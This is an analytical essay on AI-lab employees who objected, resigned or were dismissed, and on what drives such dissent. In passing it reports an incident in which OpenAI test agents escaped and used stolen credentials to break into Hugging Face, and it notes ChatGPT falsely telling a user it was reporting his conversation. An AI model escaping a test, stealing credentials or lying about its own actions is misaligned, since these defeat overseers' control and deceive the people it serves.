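In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including biased output and environmental harm. A week before Thanksgiving, a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent the holiday writing a six-page response to the criticisms and asked to discuss them. The vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. Gebru also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies. She told them to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in power had to act on those documents, and to consider outside pressure. Within days she no longer worked at Google.

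Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* contains Gebru's message and the account that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, sent to staff. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it omitted recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

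The two accounts differ on whether she resigned or Google fired her, but in both she refused to accept how Google had reviewed her research. She had thought Google might make her miserable enough to leave, but not that it would cut off her account overnight. By mid-December, over 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition calling the dismissal retaliation.

Mitchell used Twitter to criticise Google's treatment of Gebru. Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that the company accused her of downloading files and fired her in February 2021 after a five-week review. Mitchell said her team was being punished for the trauma Gebru's dismissal caused. Google said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Neither statement explains why she would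 have wanted the files. Her public complaint was about a close colleague's treatment, so loyalty could explain it just as well as integrity or a conviction about research ethics.

### Images, copyright and advertising

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's Copilot Designer, which is built on OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3, produced harmful pictures that users had not asked for. For example, he wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an image of a sexually objectified woman (WHDH). He told Microsoft, which sent him to OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reports that he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn in December 2023, deleted it when a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded this, and then went to a US Senate committee and his state's attorney general.

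In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes his complaint that he had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. He still worked there at the time, so the main consequence for him up to then was the conflict with Microsoft's lawyers.

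Jones also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, including for children, even though the company knew of risks. This is similar to the engineer's problem with the launch document, because in both cases a company was telling the public that a product was safer than an insider knew it to be. People can see that this is wrong without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Balaji's objection to OpenAI was partly legal. In an essay on his own website, he argued that training a model involves copying copyrighted works, even if the model rarely reproduces them. Copying without permission may be illegal unless it counts as "fair use", an exception in American law that courts apply case by case, so he analysed ChatGPT in particular. OpenAI maintains that fair use covers its training. Balaji thought the practice was wrong and left, but an equally honest colleague who thought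 it was lawful would have had no reason to object, so the dispute is a poor test of honesty.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, after two years of work on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She wrote in the New York Times that she did not object to advertising itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she worried that advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs could lead to manipulation. Besides this privacy concern, she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises once breaking them became profitable. She also thought the company might be losing interest in some of the larger problems AI poses for society, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*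 (2026).

Ryan Beiermeister's case is much less clear. She was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy and had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, telling her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls that allegation "absolutely false" (The Currency). The reports support counting her as someone who objected internally, but whether she was fired for it is unknown, because neither the timing nor her denial shows that the stated reason was a pretext.

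### Work for the military

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and operations in its robotics division, resigned about a week later. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but wrote that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining the limits on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human authorisation (Michigan Public (2026)). OpenAI replied that the agreement already ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* notes that Altman had already called the roll-out "opportunistic and sloppy". He also promised to renegotiate parts of the deal after staff and customers had protested, so that promise can't be credited to her resignation alone.

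Google's staff have protested against military work for years. In 2018 thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise from its public website in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal, which later grew to about a thousand. This time Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

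SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes the signatories' warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. They also said that working on the technology made them responsible for preventing its most dangerous uses. That sense of duty resembles the moral half of safety conviction, but they were worried about how a government would use today's models.

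More people have openly opposed their employer over military work than over catastrophic risk. Only 13 people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. The July 2026 letter on slowing AI development drew more signatures than the Google letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. These counts are a rough guide, because Google employs many times more people than OpenAI, and adding a name to a list of 600 is much safer than objecting alone.

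Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, did much more than sign. She worked on saving energy in the electricity grid and says that when she joined in 2023 she knew nothing about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. Google says its work there is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks. While on maternity leave, Liguori came to believe that her company was complicit in what she calls a genocide in Gaza.

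In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, Breese (2026) describes trying to change the company from inside. In August 2025 she wrote to her team asking to discuss Nimbus at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide". She also signed the letter against the Pentagon deal. When Google signed the deal anyway, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, and formally resigned in October 2026.

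She then spoke to the BBC, although her contract banned her for life from criticising Google. She had been prepared to lose her job, but was more frightened of being sued by one of the world's richest companies. About two weeks later, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. Google kept the contracts she had objected to, but people who leave in future can speak more freely, whatever their complaint.

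*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Liguori with researchers who quit over fears that AI will turn against humanity. Her resignation letter was broader than that contrast suggests, since she also wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would do more harm than good. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind the same month, is even harder to classify because he objected both on catastrophic-risk grounds and on other grounds. In a BBC report quoted at length by Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), he said Google's oversight was too weak both for military uses and for developing superintelligence safely.

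Other DeepMind staff turned to a union. They want Google to restore its promise on weapons, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed the bid to unionize, though staff outside the union had no vote. In November two unions asked a government committee to order a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff. DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees on both sides (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). At the start of December staff were still waiting to vote.

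A right to refuse work on moral grounds would protect people with very different moral concerns, including those who object to copyright infringement or to a half-tested model. Asking for this right is weak evidence that the organisers care about more than their own cause, but it could also be the easiest way to get what they want on weapons.

### Honesty or another cause?

Several of these people gave up or risked a job without mentioning catastrophe. Some may still fear it, since a resignation letter doesn't list everything a person believes. But a hidden fear of AI catastrophe is unlikely to explain all four of Jones's objection to harmful pictures, Balaji's to copyright infringement, Gebru's to a research review and Liguori's to a war. People very probably don't need to fear catastrophe to dissent, even when they could lose their job for it.

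Their objections don't show that integrity moved them. Someone who resigns over advertising may be an honest person who objects to broken promises of every kind, or she may care intensely about privacy but little about a false benchmark score. Either person could have written Hitzig's essay. Liguori's conviction about Gaza is as specific as anyone's conviction about engineered pandemics, and it seems to have had much the same effect, giving her a reason to accept a large loss.

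One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a person also objects to something unrelated. Suppose that 1,000 employees all learn of two wrongs, a privacy violation and a false benchmark score, and that 60 of them object to the first. If integrity is the cause, perhaps 200 honest employees each have a 20 percent chance of objecting to any wrong, while the other 800 have a 2.5 percent chance. That produces 40 honest objectors and 20 others. Of these 60, about 14 percent would be expected to object to the false score as well:

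(40 × .20 + 20 × .025) / 60 = .14

If people instead act on unconnected convictions, and 60 of the 1,000 object to each wrong, only 6 percent of those who objected to the privacy violation would also object to the false score. A second objection is therefore reasonably good evidence of integrity, since it is more than twice as likely if integrity explains the objections. The lack of a second objection is almost no evidence either way, because 86 percent of objectors would have none if integrity is the explanation and 94 percent would have none if unconnected convictions are. In practice the test is even weaker, since people who resign or lose their jobs over one wrong rarely get the chance to object to another at the same company.

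A quarrelsome or rich person might also object to many unrelated things, so it helps to look for objections that hurt the person's own side. An opponent of military AI who publicly corrects a fellow protester's exaggeration about Google's contract does not help the cause and may lose friends. The opponent might still do this out of quarrelsomeness, but a conviction about war would not explain it well.

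Gebru partly passes the first test. Before the dispute over her paper, she had spent two years arguing inside Google about the hiring and retention of women, racial literacy and the treatment of Black staff. A single conviction about fairness to marginalised groups would explain nearly all of these arguments, and she was herself one of the people affected. Her objection to anonymous, unexplained vetoes of research is broader, because a researcher with the opposite politics would also benefit from a rule against them.

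Hitzig accepted advertising and Kalinowski accepted military work, but both objected to how OpenAI was going about it. Blanket hostility to either activity is therefore unlikely to explain their objections, but a narrower conviction about manipulation or surveillance still could.

Alex Turner, who left DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, comes closest to passing both tests. He is an alignment researcher, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, so he may well have had safety convictions too. But *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) begins with immigration enforcement. Federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti in January 2026, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He tried to persuade Google to stop, and soon also tried to prevent a Pentagon deal without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

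Turner first approached Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, who suggested emailing three chief executives at Google and its divisions. None replied. Turner posted in an internal discussion channel, gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two for a petition asking Dean to act, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms that Google could offer instead. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Google signed anyway. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate, but doesn't claim to have won.

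Turner's criticism of people on his own side is more informative. One of them was Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. Turner had worked at Russell's research centre in Berkeley. According to Turner, Russell agreed at a conference in Paris to seek a statement supporting Anthropic, which was refusing the Pentagon's terms, and the organisers promised members a vote on it. There was no vote and no statement. One reason the organisers gave Turner was that Anthropic had already said it would not change its position. Turner could lose goodwill in a small field by publicly naming a former mentor.

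Turner also criticised Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In an article for Transformer, Turner argues that a pledge binds people "even when it is personally costly". He thinks a Google employee who has signed one can explain how staying is consistent with it, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. Someone who cared only about stopping weapons would have no reason to offer the second option, because it accepts a person who openly abandons the cause.

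Two smaller details support the same conclusion. Turner declined to publish his petition in full because he had told the signatories it was not public, even though the New York Times had already quoted parts of it. When Dean left Google in August 2026, Turner added a note to the essay that credited him with honouring the pledge but said no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal.

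This is still one man's account of his own conduct. Immigration enforcement and military AI are also related issues, since both concern the government's use of force. Most of the people Turner criticised had failed to help his campaign, so his anger at their broken promises also served the campaign. A better test would be whether he would have objected to a broken promise that helped him, for example if Dean had promised Google to stay out of the dispute and then backed the petition anyway.

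## What happened to safety staff who resisted in 2025 and 2026?

Turner chose when to leave Google and published his reasons. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety and alignment teams on 1 October 2026, and they and the company disagree about why.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a swarm of these agents escaped from the test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

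On 1 September the news site The Information ran an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. Safety researchers read that reasoning, known as the chain of thought, to notice when a model is about to misbehave. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that after the article OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security staff called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company may have been unusually nervous, because the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

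The three were also speaking out in public that month, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes some of their posts. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 percent. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK found no reporting linking these comments to the dismissals. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.

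OpenAI says the three employees it fired mishandled sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company denies firing them for raising concerns.

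The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI and in posts on X. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that contact with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still developing |
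| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared intellectual property, removed sensitive details first and checked in with his managers |

They also deny leaking to The Information. They say the article hurt their effort to get several companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. That is a fair point about motive, although someone else who wanted the same agreement might have hoped publicity would help.

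### Breach of trust or promise kept?

By 23 October, OpenAI had not publicly described the conduct or information at issue, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The day before, the Wall Street Journal had reported that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. We don't know who turned the setting on, what the chats were about, or which written rule the company thinks each person broke. Someone hiding a leak might well use disappearing messages, but many people also use them for privacy.

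The missing details may never become public. Employers rarely publish personnel files, so OpenAI's silence about them is weak evidence that its accusations are unfounded. METR knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that the lab where a safety incident happens still controls how much outsiders hear about it.

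Even with the details, readers might disagree about whether the researchers acted with integrity, because there were two promises to consider. The researchers had presumably promised to protect OpenAI's secrets. If they gave an outsider design details without permission, they broke that promise, even if they sincerely feared a catastrophe. But OpenAI had also promised the public that outsiders could check its work, and Korbak's job was to help them do so. If he told METR only what it needed to know, he was keeping the company's promise. Both descriptions could be right, since each of the three researchers may have done something different.

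In the letter, Korbak and his co-authors write that he tried to act within the policies "as they then stood", and that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". This is a good defence if the rules were unclear, but a person can try to follow a rule and still break it. OpenAI calls the policies clear, though the two sides may have different policies in mind.

The most useful detail about anyone's honesty is that Wang, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes that she had opened the sensitive email, and again asked the IT department to remove her access. Admitting this was awkward and risky, and a less honest person would probably have closed the message and kept quiet. Wang signed the letter, but the executive could easily contradict the story if it were false.

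Their safety convictions are easier to document. All three had worked on AI safety for years. Wang spent part of that time at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Balesni also stated his fear of extinction before he lost his job, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on his dismissal.

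It is less clear what they resisted. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models open to scrutiny, but neither side has described a launch they refused to support or a false statement they corrected. They lost their jobs, but if they believed that OpenAI had approved their outside contacts, they had no reason to expect that, so the loss is little evidence of courage.

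It is also unclear whether the letter changed anything. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with its recommendations to bring in outside auditors, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk to outside groups. OpenAI then said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, but Altman had promised them access before the dismissals.

### Leaving Anthropic

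Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, posted his resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as from AI and biological weapons. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions", and that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and practise what he called courageous speech. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work, and said that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

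Sharma's letter named no model, decision or false statement, though many people took it as a warning about Anthropic. He may have had a particular launch or contract in mind, or the ordinary compromises of a busy company. His wish to live by his own values sounds like integrity in Bernard Williams's sense, which is different from a report of wrongdoing. Under the rules for reading public cases, this report records his resignation and general complaint but lists his specific reason as "unknown". The financial cost to him is also "unknown", since he hasn't said what stock he gave up.

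Other safety staff changed jobs that same week without protest. Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. He said the team's research was wrapping up, and became chief futurist. A researcher who counted everyone leaving a safety role in February would group Achiam with Sharma.

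About two weeks after Sharma's letter, Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that stopping alone while rivals carried on would not make the world safer. This is close to the convinced engineer's argument for keeping quiet about the launch document. Sharma's letter doesn't mention the change, so it isn't evidence of dissent over the policy. If many employees objected, little of what they said became public.

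Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September in objection to the whole race to build more capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he said he was leaving the industry. Coxon accepted that both companies did real safety work but thought it was inadequate given the pressure they were under. He thought researchers saw the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision.

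Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct, but he did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to get AI that is far more capable than people to do what they intend.

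Coxon and Hubinger would probably have scored similarly on a questionnaire about the danger of AI, but Coxon left the industry and Hubinger stayed. They differed over what the danger required them to do. Staying does not count against Hubinger, because he publicly said something unflattering about his employer's readiness while still working there. It is unknown whether he faced any consequences. Coxon left about two months before Anthropic listed on the stock market, but he hasn't said how much stock he gave up or kept.

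Coxon was also not on a safety team. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so a study of safety conviction that covered only safety staff would have missed him. His resignation got far more attention than most. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that one House Democrat called for Congress to act "with urgency". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council's speaker then asked him to testify alongside representatives of the AI companies. Much of the attention was due to timing, because the break-in had already put AI agents in the news.

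### Steven Adler's two complaints

Steven Adler left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years of safety work there. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, and said that no lab knew how to make such systems safe. His stated reason was danger, much like Coxon's.

His later criticism was more about whether OpenAI's claims were true. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company had reduced serious mental-health problems among ChatGPT users and would relax some restrictions, including the one on erotica for adults. Adler replied in the New York Times that people should not take OpenAI's word for this, and asked the company to publish evidence. He had also studied the chat logs of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who spent about three weeks convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement,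 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, but Adler found that it had no way to do so.

Someone can fear a race to AGI without caring whether a chatbot misleads its users about a complaint, so Adler's objections to both are some evidence of general integrity. The same reasoning applies to objections to a privacy violation and a false benchmark score. But a low opinion of OpenAI would also explain both of Adler's complaints. If he had corrected an exaggeration by another of the company's critics, that would be stronger evidence of integrity.

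He also risked less than the engineer would by refusing to sign the launch document, because he no longer had a job at OpenAI to lose and the company had promised in 2024 not to cancel anyone's vested equity. A former employee can still lose friends and future job offers by criticising a lab, but gains readers and a reputation for independence.

### Signing with a thousand colleagues

Far more lab employees have expressed concern by signing a letter than by resigning. More than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Korbak et al., 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

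Signing this letter is a weak test of character, partly because so many people shared the risk. Suppose OpenAI had punished the signatories by dismissing three of its 394 at random. Each would have had a 0.8 percent chance of losing their job. For someone with $2 million in unvested stock, the expected loss would have been about $15,000. Kokotajlo had a similar holding at stake in 2024, without a large group to share the risk.

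The request was also easy to support because it asked a government to act, so employees could sign without accusing their own lab of anything. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter, and by September some executives of leading AI companies were calling for slower development, as NPR reports. An ambitious employee with no view on catastrophe could reasonably have decided that signing would help her career.

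People who signed before their employer endorsed the letter couldn't be sure how managers would react, so a researcher would learn more from the order in which people signed than from the full list of names. Missing names would be as hard to interpret as they were on the OpenAI staff letter of 2023.

An act that reveals little about someone's character can still be effective. In the experiment on attitudes to torture, even one ally helped students hold out against a majority. An engineer at OpenAI who worries about a launch can now look up hundreds of colleagues who share her general concern and ask one of them to object with her. The October dismissals may have undone some of this benefit. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If they believe her, objecting will seem more dangerous, even if she is wrong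 about why OpenAI dismissed her.

The letter also bears slightly on that dispute, because OpenAI endorsed its public call for pacing two months before dismissing Wang, who had coined the term. So OpenAI probably didn't dismiss her merely for supporting pacing, though it could still have objected to how she and her colleagues acted on that view.

### Named and anonymous insiders

Well-known cases are a poor sample. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who want to raise concerns, has tried to assemble a better one. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, of which six involve named people and 16 are anonymous. AIWI relied on public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the named people to comment but did not contact the companies.

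Three of the six are Kokotajlo, Gebru and Shane Jones. The others are Frances Haugen, who disclosed documents about harm caused by Facebook's products; Jack Poulson, who left Google over a censored search engine for China; and Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla. Only Kokotajlo's case was about catastrophe from advanced AI. The five-to-one split is weaker support for general integrity than it may seem, because AIWI chose the cases and four of the six people worked at large technology companies where fear of AI catastrophe was probably rare at the time. Each of the other five could also have acted on a specific conviction about something else.

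All six tried internal channels before going outside, as research on Honesty-Humility would predict of honest people. AIWI also found that every case led to some change at the company. That can't be typical, because if half of 70 cases had led to a change, six picked at random would all have done so only about one time in 80. People are less likely to hear about whistleblowers who achieved nothing.

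Their later lives have varied widely. Jones still works for the company he criticised, and three of the six have founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but can't find work. Someone deciding whether to report a problem can't know which of these outcomes to expect.

Journalists made all 16 anonymous cases public in about a year, up to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five xAI. In one, which closely resembles the launch document case, insiders reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, more than 30 current and former workers said that xAI's model Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Other insiders revealed that Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have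 romantic conversations with minors, or alleged that the company had submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark.

These disclosures cover a wide range of wrongs, so they support the view that people at AI companies object to much more than catastrophic risk. They reveal little about why any one person objected. An anonymous source may be honest in everything, afraid of AI, angry about a missed promotion or hoping to help a rival. The journalist may know the motive, but readers can't check what the source said or did before. Readers often can't tell whether a case rests on one employee or 30.

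Anonymity also makes honesty harder to judge. Suppose the engineer gives a reporter the true number of tests, and her manager asks the next day whether she was the source. If she says no, she has corrected a deception of the public and lied to a colleague. Many people would forgive the lie, but a strict scorer would have to count both the correction and the lie.

An anonymous source takes less risk than one who is named, but the risk can still be serious. AIWI's collection includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and internal messages. The team reportedly used it to check news stories based on leaks against this material and identify who had seen the information.

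AIWI found 16 anonymous reports in a year and only six named cases over a much longer period, and concludes that anonymous reports now far outnumber public ones. But it picked both sets from a larger pool, and the six named cases omit Balaji and Aschenbrenner, among others. The comparison is too loose to show that staff have become more afraid to give their names.

A survey could reach people who never spoke to a journalist. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and how their companies handle reports. The survey was still open in June 2026 and had no results. Its answers will come from volunteers, who may be unusually worried or trusting. The most cautious staff may not take part, because AIWI promises to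 collect no metadata but also says it checks for impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

The topics AIWI lists for its survey include neither general integrity nor safety conviction. A few added questions about both could start to fill in the missing data on how common each trait is among staff who saw a problem and kept quiet.

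## How much depends on the company rather than the person?

Staff who see a problem and keep quiet may be as honest and as worried about AI as the colleagues who speak up. Their manager may punish bad news, or everyone around them may have already signed off. If such circumstances decide most cases, a lab would gain little by selecting staff for either trait.

### Apples and barrels

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled 136 samples with 43,914 people to compare how the person, the issue and the organisation contribute to unethical choices at work. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review for the British professional body for personnel managers, lists some of the correlations.

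| Source | Factor | Link with unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Machiavellianism (manipulating others and expecting the worst of them) | More, .27 |
| Person | More advanced moral reasoning | Fewer, .16 |
| Issue | Wide agreement that the act is wrong | Fewer, .34 |
| Organisation | Climate of self-interest | More, .14 |
| Organisation | Climate of concern for others | Fewer, .29 |
| Organisation | Climate of following principles | Fewer, .31 |
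| Organisation | Having a code of conduct | Almost none, .07 |
| Organisation | Enforcing the code | Fewer, .41 |

Conduct is mostly linked more strongly to the issue and the organisation than to the person. Enforcing a code of conduct has the strongest link, while just having one makes almost no difference. A lab's rule that launch documents must be accurate probably does little if nobody has ever got into trouble for breaking it.

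However, the personal factors in the list don't include honesty itself. Pletzer and colleagues found a corrected correlation of -.42 between Honesty-Humility and misconduct, about as strong as the link with enforcement. The figures for climate may also be too high, because they rely on employees' descriptions of their own company, and employees who cut corners have a reason to say that everyone there does.

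Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to conditions. Barends and colleagues summarise Belle and Cantarelli's analysis of 137 experiments, mostly with students. In the 19 that varied how closely people were watched, monitoring reduced unethical behaviour by 0.84 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a correlation of about .39, the same figure that Ones and colleagues found between overt integrity tests and misconduct among job applicants. Social influences, such as seeing other people misbehave, had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. Time pressure also made people behave worse, which is a reason to ask engineers for approval well before a launch.

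The company seems to matter about as much as an employee's honesty does, but personal traits still matter. When two engineers at the same lab get the same request from the same manager and only one refuses, the lab's code of conduct can't explain the difference.

A person's character and their workplace can also interact. Barends and colleagues describe research in which people who risked exclusion from their work group were more willing to do wrong on the organisation's behalf, but only if belonging mattered a lot to them. An engineer with close friends outside the lab may therefore find it easier to refuse to take part in wrongdoing than an equally honest colleague whose whole social life is there.

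### Reporting a friend or a boss

The review by Barends and colleagues leaves out whistleblowing, and a company that prevents theft may still discourage dissent. In *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing*, Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis (2022) examined how reporting depends on who did wrong. They pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, most of whom read about misconduct and said whether they would report it.

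People were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report someone they felt close to, and 0.34 standard deviations more willing to report a colleague of their own rank than a superior. If half of all observers would report, about 39 percent would report a friend, compared with 61 percent for someone more distant. About 58 percent would report a peer, compared with 42 percent for a boss. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had found that closeness made people more willing to report, perhaps because their analysis mixed friendship with rank.

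Both gaps are at least as large as the one between people high and low in Honesty-Humility, who averaged roughly 57 and 43 percent. Whether the engineer's manager is also her friend might therefore predict what she will do as well as her honesty does. But all these experiments measured intentions, which are a poor guide to actual reporting.

The results for friendship also varied a lot. In one experiment, Chinese software engineers knew that a project was failing and that its leader had asked the team to hide this from senior management. Closeness lowered their willingness to report by 0.61 standard deviations. In another, a colleague was exaggerating how well a device detected cancer in children, and closeness lowered willingness to report by only 0.12 standard deviations. Friendship may matter less when the lie puts a child's life at risk, but the experiments can't establish that because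 they also involved different people in different countries.

### How responsible people can make an irresponsible company

If circumstances matter this much, a company could behave badly without employing bad people. In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik observes that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. Suppose a lab must either take a 10 percent chance of destroying the world or accept a certain loss of 20 percent of its market share. A lab that cared only about money would take the chance. Kovarik argues that it could do so even if every employee preferred to lose the market share, and describes several ways this could happen.

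One way a company can affect conduct is through selective hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, applicants' estimates are scattered around that figure, and one applicant in six puts it below 5 percent. A lab that hires only from that sixth will have staff who sincerely believe the risk is acceptable. They could all be honest and still underestimate the risk. A lab could also hire people who are too shy to object.

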